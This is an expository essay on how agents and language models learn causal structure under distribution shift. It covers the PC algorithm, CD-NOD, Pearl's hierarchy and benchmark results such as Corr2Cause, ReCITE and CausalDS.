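A deployed model usually has to notice a change for itself. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn about their environment only from what they see as they act. If two environments present the same state but require different actions there, an agent that performs almost optimally in both must have a different memory in each when it reaches that state. For example, two conversations may end with the same question about who governs a country, one before an election and one after it. A model can answer correctly both times only if something earlier in the conversation, or in its stored knowledge, distinguishes the two.

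Yamin and colleagues measure the difference between the two distributions of memory contents by their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They prove that it is at least

1 − η₁ − η₂, with η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

for each environment. Here ε is how far the agent's total reward can fall short of the best, ρ is a lower limit on the probability of reaching the shared state, γᵗ is the discount on rewards at that time, and g is the cost of a wrong action there. If ε = 0.05, ρ = 1, γᵗ = 0.5 and g = 1 in both environments, each η is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8.

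This is much less than a causal model. A single bit recording whether the election has happened would be enough, and environments that call for the same actions don't need to be separated, however different their mechanisms. Yamin and colleagues need further conditions to recover the transition probabilities from memory. One is that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of actions for a range of additional goals that test one-step predictions.

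An agent that already has a causal model could use it to work out which shift has occurred. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) give the agent a joint belief about the current state and the shift, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.) They prove that a mathematical property that standard planning methods rely on still holds with this extra uncertainty. The agent may never settle on one explanation, though. If a fair coin starts landing heads three quarters of the time, someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning every tail into a head and half of the original heads into tails.

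### When decisions change the environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the assumption that an agent's decisions do not affect its environment. In one of their examples, a controller turns on a sprinkler, which wets the grass and thereby affects the reward. Robust agents must still have learned the causal model in such cases, and under some conditions, information from a single robust agent is enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

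Recovering the model takes more prior knowledge than before. The version of the algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, requires the observer to already know the variables, the utility function and the causal links immediately around the decision. It also requires the probabilities for every variable that the decision directly affects, so the algorithm takes the immediate effects of the agent's actions as an input. The set of shifts still includes all mixtures of local interventions.

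### Causes inside a language model

No one has tested these theorems on a language model across anything close to the full set of shifts, but researchers can also apply causal analysis to the network itself. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether the internal steps that produce a model's correct answers on familiar prompts can predict which unfamiliar prompts it will get right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

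One task was to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Researchers had already found that the model's behaviour on this task matched a simple algorithm that checks the price against each limit and combines the results. They could locate the activations that carried an intermediate result by copying activations from one prompt to another and seeing whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted.

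Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the activations at these locations from a new prompt into the model's runs on several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs consistently change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the intermediate result correctly for the new prompt, and the method predicts that the model will answer it correctly.

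They compared it with the model's confidence in its own output and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For confidence, the table shows the score of the best version they tried.

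| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within limits | Different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which person a sentence refers to | Different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts about entities | Different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | Added distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
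| Following an instruction | Longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts tested. Many internal features predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but the few that still did so on altered prompts were mostly features that influenced the model's answers. This result resembles the argument for invariant predictors, with the network itself as the causal system.

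The method is less useful when researchers know little about how the model solves a task. On unaltered general-knowledge questions, confidence scored 0.81 and counterfactual simulation 0.79. Those questions cover subjects from law to algebra and have little in common beyond the multiple-choice format, so researchers had no detailed algorithm to check for.

These causes inside the network are different from a model of causes in the world. An activation that represents "the price is above the lower limit" causes the model's answer, but a comparison of two numbers isn't a causal relation between prices and anything else. A model could also have a reliable internal mechanism for retrieving the name of a president, which would work equally well after an election had made the name wrong. All the shifts in the experiment left the correct rule unchanged. Counterfactual simulation can detect that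 a familiar mechanism has failed on an unusual prompt, but it wouldn't detect a problem if the mechanism worked as before and returned an outdated fact.

### When supplying the causal graph helps

Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) tested whether an explicit graph of causes in the world improves predictions. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, they trained networks to predict what happens next in simulated games where several agents must coordinate. In one game, agents have to open a red door and then a blue one. In another, they have to pass each other in a narrow corridor.

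Expert demonstrations make causes hard to identify because skilled agents act together for reasons that the data do not record. Ghosh and colleagues compare this to a driving system that learns to accelerate when the next car moves, when both cars are really responding to a green light. They weakened such correlations by mixing random actions into the demonstrations:

P^σ(a | s) = (1 − σ) π_expert(a | s) + σ ζ(a)

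where ζ is a random choice of action and σ, here a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the intervention. A causal discovery algorithm then estimated a graph from the demonstrations, and most of the networks used it to weight their inputs. One type of network had no graph.

Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs also predicted better under unfamiliar policies. But the random actions caused both improvements. Among models trained with the same σ, the association disappeared. When the networks could observe the whole state, the one without a graph did as well as the causal one. Raising σ reduced errors under adversarial policies by up to a hundredfold, while adding demonstrations at the same σ made little difference.

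The graph did help when agents saw only part of the state and when the layout of the game changed. A corrupted graph was worse than no graph, and it did more harm to models trained with more random actions. So a designer who supplies a graph needs to be fairly confident that it is right.

Too much randomness also hurt transfer to some altered layouts, and the amount of data that randomising requires rises quickly with the number of agents. For n agents and N samples, Ghosh and colleagues derive an error bound proportional to 1/√(Nσⁿ) in environments with finitely many states. With σ = 0.5, going from two agents to four would require four times as much data for the same guarantee.

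These results fit the theorems better than they fit the case for building causal graphs into models. A network without an explicit graph can learn the consequences of actions if its data contain enough actions chosen independently of the circumstances. Ordinary text contains far fewer such actions, because people mostly write about things they and others did for reasons.

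## What observation alone can reveal about causes

A model that learns causes from ordinary text has to infer them mostly from patterns of association. Different causal structures can produce the same patterns, so some questions about causes remain unanswered however much data there is.

### Three explanations for one table

The original outbreak table fits three explanations equally well: outbreaks (X) cause newspaper reports (Y), reports cause outbreaks, or both have a hidden common cause, such as a heatwave that makes people feverish and also prompts stories about fever. These explanations differ only in what they predict would happen under an intervention.

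| Explanation | P(X=1) after do(Y=1) | P(Y=1) after do(X=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks cause reports | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reports cause outbreaks | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Something hidden causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Thomas (2025) points out in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that any rule that uses only the observed distribution must give the same answer in all three cases, even though the correct answers differ. A larger neural network would therefore not help.

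Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) show how general the problem is in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They sort questions into three layers: what we should expect after seeing something, what would happen if somebody did something, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the next unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. For the first two layers, the result holds for every model, so complete knowledge of what we should expect after seeing something always leaves some questions about the effects of actions unanswered.

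For any model, the proof constructs a second model that produces the same observations, but in which intervening on one observed variable never affects another. If the observed variables depend on each other, the second model can have a single hidden variable that drives all of them.

A lack of correlation doesn't prove a lack of causation either. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and half of those who take it recover, as do half of those who don't. The drug may be useless, but the data would look the same if a quarter of all patients would recover only with the drug and happened not to receive it. Giving everyone the drug would then raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters.

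Experiments can show the effects of actions, but they usually leave open some questions about what would have happened in particular past cases had someone acted differently. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove that no experiment can verify an assumption strong enough to settle all such questions.

Causal discovery is still possible under the hierarchy theorem, which applies to inference without causal assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues note that fairly mild assumptions are often enough to recover parts of a causal graph from observations.

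### Markov equivalence

A third variable provides a new kind of evidence, because two variables may be related overall but unrelated once we know the third. Suppose outbreaks cause reports, and reports cause a rush at the pharmacy (Z). If each variable agrees with the one before it nine times in ten, a rush occurs in 82% of weeks with an outbreak and 18% of weeks without one. But in weeks with a report, the probability of a rush is 90% whether or not there is an outbreak, so outbreaks and rushes are independent given reports.

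The same figures fit a reversed chain, from the pharmacy to the outbreak, and a fork in which reports cause both outbreaks and rushes. These graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences, so tests of independence cannot distinguish between them.

A collider, a variable that two arrows point into, leaves a different pattern. Suppose the newspaper prints a fever story whenever there is an outbreak or a shortage of other news (S). Suppose also that outbreaks and shortages each occur in half of all weeks, independently of each other. When a story appears, the probability of an outbreak is two thirds. It rises to 1 if we learn that other news was plentiful, and falls to a half if we learn that it was scarce.

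| Graph | The two outer variables overall | The two outer variables given the middle one | Arrows that tests can orient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain or fork | Dependent | Independent | Neither |
| Collider | Independent | Dependent | Both |

No chain or fork produces the collider's pattern, so both arrows must point at the report. In general, two graphs without loops are Markov equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not connected to each other.

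### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, finds the equivalence class by testing for independence. Suppose we record all four variables above. Outbreaks and news shortages cause reports, which cause rushes at the pharmacy.

1. PC connects every pair of variables, which gives six edges without arrows.
2. It tests each pair for independence. Outbreaks and news shortages are independent, so it deletes the edge between them and records that no other variable was needed to separate them.
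3. It tests the remaining pairs again, given one neighbouring variable, then two, and so on. Rushes are independent of outbreaks given reports, and of news shortages given reports, so two more edges go. PC records that reports separated both pairs.
4. It looks for colliders. Reports are connected to both outbreaks and news shortages, but were not needed to separate them, so arrows run from both to reports.
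5. It orients any other edge whose direction now follows. An arrow from rushes to reports would create a collider that the tests ruled out, so the arrow must run from reports to rushes.

Nobody could orient that last arrow from outbreaks, reports and rushes alone. Recording news shortages settled it.

The PC algorithm tests only sets of neighbours because two unconnected variables are always independent given the direct causes of one of them, as *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) explains. This makes PC practical for thousands of variables if each has few connections, according to *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015). Its output often contains edges without arrows. In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) warn that it is easy to read too much into such a graph, which represents a whole class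 of possible graphs.

### How PC goes wrong

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) lists four assumptions behind the PC algorithm: the causal Markov condition, faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and correct test results. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not influence, given its direct causes.

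Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. It fails when two effects cancel. Let X, Y and Z now be departures from the average in illness, press coverage and pharmacy sales:

Y = X + e₁
Z = Y − X + e₂

Worried readers of the coverage go to the pharmacy, while illness keeps other customers at home. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = e₁ + e₂. The two effects of illness on sales happen to cancel, so sales are independent of illness. PC would therefore delete the edge between illness and sales, even though it is real. It would then treat coverage as a collider and wrongly conclude that sales cause coverage, reversing the true direction.

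Exact cancellation is unlikely. Ibeling and Icard cite a result showing that, for any given graph, smoothly distributed parameters violate faithfulness with probability zero. But with a limited sample, a near-cancellation can look the same as an exact one.

A hidden common cause leads PC to leave an edge between variables that do not influence each other. A related algorithm, FCI (Fast Causal Inference), allows for hidden common causes and marks the edge ends it cannot determine. It needs more tests than PC and leaves more of the causal structure undetermined.

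According to Averin and colleagues, arguably the most fragile assumption in practice is that the tests give correct results. If a test misses a real dependence, PC deletes a true edge, which can cause it to misdirect arrows elsewhere in the graph. Tests also lose power as they condition on more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables divide the data into as many as 1,024 groups, many of which may contain almost no observations.

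### Functional form and experiments

Restricting how an effect can depend on its cause can show which of two variables causes the other, even when no other variables are observed. A common restriction is that the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise. Suppose X is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and Y is X plus independent noise with the same distribution. If Y is 20, X must be 10, but if Y is 10, X could be anything from 0 to 10. X therefore can't be written as a function of Y plus independent noise, because the size of the noise would depend on Y.

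Observations alone can identify the whole causal model when the relations are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden common causes. If the noise is normally distributed, the asymmetry between cause and effect disappears. Le Priol and colleagues studied adaptation speed using linearly related normal variables and categorical variables with unrestricted distributions, because observation cannot determine the causal direction in either case. Outbreaks and reports are categorical variables, as are many of the things people write about.

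This approach can also fail when the data change. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the effect is 0.3 times the cause plus noise in one dataset and 0.7 times the cause plus noise in another. Within each dataset, the noise is independent of the cause. But if we merge the datasets and fit a single line, the errors depend on the cause, and the test no longer identifies the direction.

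Experiments don't require assumptions about functional form. If the town's newspaper printed fever stories in randomly chosen weeks and outbreaks stayed just as common, the stories would not be causing outbreaks. Experiments can always identify the causal structure if there are no hidden common causes and faithfulness holds. But they may be expensive or unethical, and they can't be run on news from the past.

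### Change as evidence

Changes in the world can partly replace experiments. Huang and colleagues treat a change in the data's distribution as a naturally occurring soft intervention. In an ordinary experiment, the investigator knows which variable the intervention affected, but here the method has to identify it. Their method, CD-NOD (Constraint-based causal Discovery from heterogeneous/NOnstationary Data), does this by adding a variable C, which records the time or environment of each observation and stands in for whatever unobserved factors have changed.

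CD-NOD begins by connecting every pair of variables, including C. It then tests whether each variable is independent of C, either overall or given some of the other variables. If a variable is independent, CD-NOD removes its edge to C. The remaining edges to C mark the variables whose mechanisms have changed.

Next, CD-NOD looks for edges between the other variables, as PC does, but its tests can also condition on C. Conditioning on C matters because unrelated things can change together. Suppose fever outbreaks and traffic complaints each occur in 10% of weeks in one decade and 90% in the next, and are independent within each decade. Over both decades they occur together in 41% of weeks, compared with the 25% we would expect if they were independent overall. PC would connect them, but CD-NOD removes the edge because the association disappears when it conditions on the decade, which is C in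 this example.

It can then orient edges next to a changed mechanism by treating C as if it were a cause:

- After the vaccination campaign, outbreaks and reports both become rarer, but reports are independent of the date given outbreaks. The change therefore reaches reports through outbreaks, and the arrow runs from outbreaks to reports.
- After a new editor halves the coverage of outbreaks, reports depend on the date but outbreaks do not. Reports are then a collider between the date and outbreaks, which again gives an arrow from outbreaks to reports.

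CD-NOD therefore gets the direction right after the change of editor, where adaptation speed would have favoured the wrong one.

### When both mechanisms change

These tests are not enough if the outbreak rate and the newspaper's habits both change, because both variables then keep their edges to C. CD-NOD instead checks whether the changes are related. Suppose outbreaks occur in 50% of weeks in some periods and 10% in others, and the newspaper covers 90% of them in some periods and 50% in others. It always reports fever in 10% of weeks without an outbreak. Each of the four combinations occurs in one period.

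| Period | P(X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1) | P(X=1 given Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

In the causal direction, from outbreaks to reports, the outbreak rate gives no information about the coverage rate. In the reverse direction, the frequency of reports and the probability of an outbreak given a report both fall from each period to the next. If reports caused outbreaks, it would be an odd coincidence for these two separate mechanisms to change together.

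Huang and colleagues measure the dependence between the changes with a statistic Δ, calculated once for each direction. They infer X → Y if

Δ(X → Y) < Δ(Y → X)

and Y → X if the inequality is reversed. If both values exceed a threshold, they conclude that some common factor is changing both mechanisms, and leave the direction open. Real data would need many more than four periods to establish that two changes are unrelated. The method can also follow gradual changes without dividing time into periods.

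### What CD-NOD assumes about change

CD-NOD's central assumption is that mechanisms change independently, so a war that altered both disease rates and newspaper staffing could leave the causal direction undetermined. CD-NOD can work even if every mechanism changes, whereas invariant causal prediction requires the outcome's mechanism to stay fixed. It therefore assumes less about how many mechanisms change than the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis does. If nothing changes near an edge, however, CD-NOD may provide no more information about the edge's direction than PC does.

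CD-NOD allows hidden common causes only if they stay constant within each environment or vary smoothly with time. Economic policy might meet this condition, but a heatwave that comes and goes within an environment would not. When two variables share a hidden cause that meets the condition, a change in just one of their mechanisms can still reveal the causal direction between them. If both mechanisms change, even independently, CD-NOD cannot determine the direction. The method also assumes faithfulness in the enlarged graph and no selection bias, which is a strong requirement for text archives.

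Huang and colleagues tested CD-NOD on simulated systems of six variables, in which four to six mechanisms changed, using 600 to 1,500 observations. On average, at least 97% of the mechanisms it marked as changed had changed, and it found between 89% and 96% of those that had. Plain PC added many false edges. These are good results for a small problem, but the time for each independence test grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data makes a test take about eight times as long.

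On the daily returns of ten Hong Kong stocks from 2006 to 2010, PC found five more connections than CD-NOD did. Four of these were among finance and property companies, which may have been responding to the same changes in the economy. Several of the estimated changes in mechanism fell around the financial crisis. These results are plausible, but nobody knows the true causal graph of the stock market, so they are weaker evidence than the simulations.

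### How much change is enough

A distribution has to change in enough different ways to reveal the whole graph. Rathod, Belsare and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Causal Identification with Temporal Heterogeneity*, study linear systems in which the causal effects stay fixed and only the amount of noise in each variable changes. For d variables, if the changes at any one time step provide r independent pieces of information, a method that uses only variances and correlations needs at least

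T ≥ d/r

time steps, rounded up. With 20 variables and r = 4, that is five steps. Repeating the same change many times does not help, because it adds no new information about the graph.

Extreme events increase the amount of data these methods need. Rathod and colleagues model them with Student's t distribution, which produces more extreme values as its parameter ν gets smaller. For ν above 4, the required sample grows, relative to normally distributed noise, in proportion to

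1 + 3/(ν − 4)

This factor is 1.5 for ν = 10 and 4 for ν = 5. A record dominated by a few crises may therefore be hard to learn from even if it contains a lot of change.

CD-NOD also needs to know when or where each observation was made. News articles usually have dates, but other contexts, such as the community a speaker belongs to, are harder to observe. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) addresses the case where contexts are unlabeled and the method has to infer whether and how the causal graph changes within a dataset. This method still needs measured variables, and the text a language model starts with rarely records the same variables consistently. Text does, however, contain many statements about what causes what.

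## Learning causes from text

Text can state the direction of causation. Years of records of fever outbreaks and newspaper reports can leave open whether the outbreaks caused the reports or the reverse, but a journalist can settle this by writing that the newspaper ran a fever story because people had fallen ill. Text also contains the results of experiments, so a language model's training data, unlike a table of outbreaks and reports, are not purely observational.

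Text is badly organised as data, though. One journalist may call an event an "outbreak", another may call it "a wave of sickness", and a third may mention only that the school has closed. Writers also choose what to cover. If a newspaper prints a fever story whenever there is an outbreak or a shortage of other news, its archive of these stories omits every week that had neither. Within the archive, outbreaks are rarer in weeks when other news was scarce, so a shortage of news would seem to prevent outbreaks.

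"Learning causes from text" can mean any of four tasks, and a model may do well at one and badly at another.

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a causal fact | A question, such as whether outbreaks lead to fever reports | An answer that its training text contained |
| Inferring causes from correlations | A description of which variables are related, and under what conditions | The causal claims that follow |
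| Extracting a causal graph | A document | The variables and arrows that the author had in mind |
| Proposing variables | A collection of documents | A table that a statistical method can analyse |

### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues (2023) called language models "causal parrots" that repeat causal knowledge from their training data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, quote a version of the argument that models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". According to this argument, a model trained to predict text learns which descriptions tend to occur together. It can correctly answer that altitude affects temperature because people have written so, without having worked this out from temperature data. On this view, we should not expect it to handle causal questions that nobody has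 already answered in writing.

Reciting is still useful, and people also learn most of their science by reading, but a recited claim is only as current as the text it came from. Some claims stay true longer than others. The claim that outbreaks lead to reports remained true after the new editor cut the coverage of outbreaks. It would become false if the newspaper stopped covering health altogether, but the archive would still contain years of articles supporting it.

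### Inferring causes from described correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark designed so that a model could not pass by reciting memorized text. Each problem describes statistical relations among two to six variables, identified only by letters, and asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and C each correlate with B but are independent given B, it does not follow that A directly causes B. If A and C are independent without conditioning on B, then B must be a collider and the claim follows.

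The questions come from every distinct graph of up to six variables, with Markov equivalent graphs grouped together. A claim counts as valid only if it is true in every graph in its group. The premise also states that there are no hidden variables.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score. It combines precision P, the share of accepted claims that are valid, with recall R, the share of valid claims that the model accepts:

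F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Always answering "no" scores 0, and guessing at random scores about 20 out of 100. None of the 17 models tested without extra training scored above 34. The best fine-tuned model scored 95, but its score fell to 55 when the claims were reworded and to 68 when the alphabet used for the variable names was reversed. The model had apparently learned patterns in the benchmark's wording.

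Later models do much better without fine-tuning. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) improved the scores of five models by asking them a series of questions that followed the steps of the PC algorithm. The results held up when names and wording were changed. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering, and compared a single prompt outlining the PC algorithm with four separate prompts, one for each main stage.

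| Model | Prompting | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Single question | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One prompt outlining PC | 65 |
| o3-mini | One prompt outlining PC | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Four prompts | 80 |
| o3-mini | Four prompts | 84 |

With four separate prompts, o3-mini identified the colliders and the connections between variables almost perfectly. It made most of its errors at the last stage, when it had to decide whether a claim was true in every graph that remained possible. Using separate prompts increased the text it processed per question from about 4,000 tokens to 11,000.

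These results count against the strongest form of the parrot argument, since nobody has written down what causes A or B. The models did have a procedure to follow, because the PC algorithm appears in textbooks and the prompts listed its steps, but applying a procedure to new cases is still more than reciting a fact. An ordinary program could run PC on the same premises without mistakes, so the practical value of this skill depends on whether models can also handle documents that state the correlations less clearly.

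### Extracting a graph from a real document

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReCITE, a benchmark built from academic papers that contain a causal loop diagram. These diagrams show the variables in a system and the arrows between them, including loops through which a variable eventually affects itself. The researchers found 646 candidates from two open-access publishers and kept 292 that had a single main diagram. Students copied each diagram into text. When a second person copied 37 of them, the two versions disagreed on only 27 of 879 arrows.

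The graphs average 25 variables and 37 arrows, and the largest has 140 variables. Saklad and colleagues removed the figures and any passages that revealed the graph, leaving an average of about 40,000 characters per paper. They asked each model to reconstruct the graph and told it how many variables to include, because the same system can be described in more or less detail.

Another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, judged the answers. For precision, it gave an arrow credit if either the diagram or the text supported it. For recall, it measured how much of the diagram the tested model had recovered, giving more weight to the central parts. The table shows five of the ten models. The "strict" column counts only arrows that match the diagram, with no partial credit.

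| Model | Edge precision | Edge recall | Overall F1 | Strict edge F1 | Edge F1 with variable names supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.305 | 0.535 | 0.297 | 0.551 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.804 | 0.309 | 0.510 | 0.253 | 0.520 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.865 | 0.281 | 0.501 | 0.275 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.773 | 0.231 | 0.460 | 0.226 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.615 | 0.111 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.266 |

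The best overall score, 0.535, must include credit for finding variables, because a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.31 could not give an F1 above about 0.45 for arrows alone.

Between 85% and 90% of the arrows that the models drew had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched the paper's diagram. When a model found a correct connection, it almost never reversed the direction. The models mainly failed to select the relations that the papers' diagrams included.

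One example is a paper on rural livelihoods in China's Qinba Mountains. Its diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and arable land to grain output, and the text describes land and climate as the basic conditions for farming. DeepSeek R1 mentioned rainfall while reasoning but left it and sunshine out of its graph. It also linked arable land to cash crops instead of grain, and added an arrow from flexible loans to cash crops.

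Choosing the same variables as Saklad and colleagues seems to account for much of the models' difficulty. Supplying the correct variable names raised Claude Opus 4.5's strict edge score from 0.297 to 0.551, and all ten models gained between 0.15 and 0.29. Even with the names, the models missed nearly half of the arrows. Saklad and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning is the main obstacle because they compare 0.551 with a score of 0.535 without the names. But the 0.535 includes generous credit that the 0.551 does not, so the strict edge score is a fairer comparison.

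Scores also depended on how much of the graph the text mentioned. DeepSeek R1 labelled each variable as explicit, implicit or absent, and on average about 12% were absent. F1 for the papers that mentioned the smallest share of their variables was roughly half that for the papers that mentioned the largest share. The length of the paper and the size of the graph mattered much less. A reader can only guess at a variable that the text never mentions, so probably no reader could get a perfect score.

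### How far to trust the ReCITE scores

Using a language model to mark these graphs is convenient but imperfect. Saklad and colleagues compared four possible judges and found correlations of 0.78 to 0.91 between their scores, so the ranking of models is fairly dependable. The absolute scores are less dependable, since Gemini 3 Flash gave marks about 0.12 lower than DeepSeek v3.2, which is more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Agreement among language models also doesn't show that human experts would agree with them.

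The diagrams are also an imperfect standard of truth. They record what a paper's authors assumed about a system, and later experiments might contradict those assumptions. Other experts could reasonably draw a different graph from the same text. Saklad and colleagues asked an economist to work on the Qinba paper, and the economist found the same three causes but connected them to household income. Their case study shows only part of one graph, so there is no human score to compare with 0.535. About 90% of the diagrams also contain loops, which PC and most of the other methods discussed so far rule out.

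The newest models in these tests date from November and December 2025. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on a related task, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It reversed ReCITE's order by first generating a causal graph and then having a language model write a short story to match it. Every model recovered the graph almost perfectly, so extraction seems to be solved for short texts that describe the whole graph. Real papers are much longer and leave things out, so we cannot infer from these results how the same models would score on ReCITE.

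### Recognising that a question has no answer

After reading the graph correctly, the models in CausalDS still had to judge whether it allowed them to answer a causal question from the data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both the farmers' decision and the erosion, but nobody has measured it. Comparing irrigated fields with other fields would therefore mix up the effects of irrigation and permeability.

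The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, so economists would call it an instrument. An instrument can be used to estimate the average effect only with further assumptions, for example that irrigation does the same damage to every field. The most common reasoning error in CausalDS was to claim, usually because the story contained an instrument, that the data could answer a question when the graph did not support this.

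GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 96% of the questions with right-or-wrong answers on an exam modelled on real datasets, and 90% on a harder exam. Gemma 4 26B, the weakest model, scored 59% and 47%. Leban and colleagues found that models could answer nearly every answerable question correctly and still decline only about half of the unanswerable ones. This is a serious fault in a model facing changed data, because the model may mistake an association for a causal effect and revise the wrong mechanism.

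### The causal confusion argument

A broader objection is that training on a fixed collection of text leaves models causally confused, however large the collection. Training rewards any association that improves predictions, including one that comes from an unobserved common cause. Such an association changes whenever the common cause becomes more or less frequent.

Suppose that heatwaves draw crowds to the swimming pool and cause heatstroke, but the pool has no effect on heatstroke. In a week with a heatwave, the pool has a 90% chance of being crowded and the hospital has an 80% chance of treating heatstroke. In other weeks, the chances are 30% and 10%. A model reads about pools and hospitals in two regions, but never about the weather.

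| Region | Weeks with a heatwave | Chance of heatstroke when the pool is crowded | Chance of heatstroke if free tickets fill the pool every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 50% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| North | 10% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Both, in equal amounts | 30% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

If the model cannot tell the regions apart, the best it can learn is the average, 0.49, which is wrong in both. More text from the same mixture would only make its estimate of that average more precise. The error gets worse if the model controls the free tickets, because its own actions then determine when the pool is crowded. It would expect the tickets to cause heatstroke even though they have no effect on it.

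Part of this problem is easy to fix. Articles often reveal where and when they were written, so a model that identified the region could use 0.63 in the south and 0.28 in the north. That would correct its forecasts but not its view of the tickets. To correct that view, it needs to know about the heat, and people do write about why pools fill up in summer. Training a model to predict those explanations encourages it to learn them. The model could therefore learn both the association and the causal explanation, but this argument does not show which would guide its actions.

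Further training might help if it included the results of the model's own actions, since giving out tickets at random would break the link between pools and heatwaves. Training on newer articles might not, because it could replace an old misleading association with a new one.

### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Lampinen and colleagues argue that passive training can teach a model more than associations, because data about other people's interventions are still interventional when the model only reads them. They are responding to Pearl, who had argued that a learner cannot get beyond association by optimising some property of observed data. They also argue that a model could learn from data about interventions how to run its own experiments, then use that strategy on a system it has never encountered.

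The first experiment used a small neural network that learned by imitating an expert. Each episode involved five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph. The expert intervened on every variable to see its effect, then chose the best intervention to raise a target variable. In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, the network had to raise E in graphs where D was the strongest influence on E.

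The network earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had preceded the highest value of E. It also learned to experiment only on relevant variables when a cue identified them, including in combinations absent from its training. It did much worse when the researchers replaced its experiments with passive observation. Reducing the number of different causal graphs in training from 1,277 to 195 led to overfitting.

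They then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The task was a game about objects with a colour, a shape and a texture. Choosing an object earned a reward if it was unique in one particular property, but Chinchilla was not told which. It could change an object's colour, for example, and see whether choosing that object earned a reward. After three such trials, it had to choose among three new objects, each unique in a different property.

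The prompt contained four example games. When these covered only colour and shape, Chinchilla had to infer that texture mattered in the new game. It could do this when the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning, most reliably with both, but it failed without either. This suggests that explanations in ordinary text may help models learn more than the associations in the surrounding text.

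These experiments refute the general claim that passive learners cannot acquire causal skills, but they do not show that ordinary training gives a model correct beliefs about the world. The games had few variables and few possible actions, and the examples came from an expert who experimented systematically. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies. Knowing how to experiment is also of little use to a model that cannot act. A customer service system might try two responses to a new kind of complaint and compare the results, but a model that summarises the news cannot intervene in the events it reads about.

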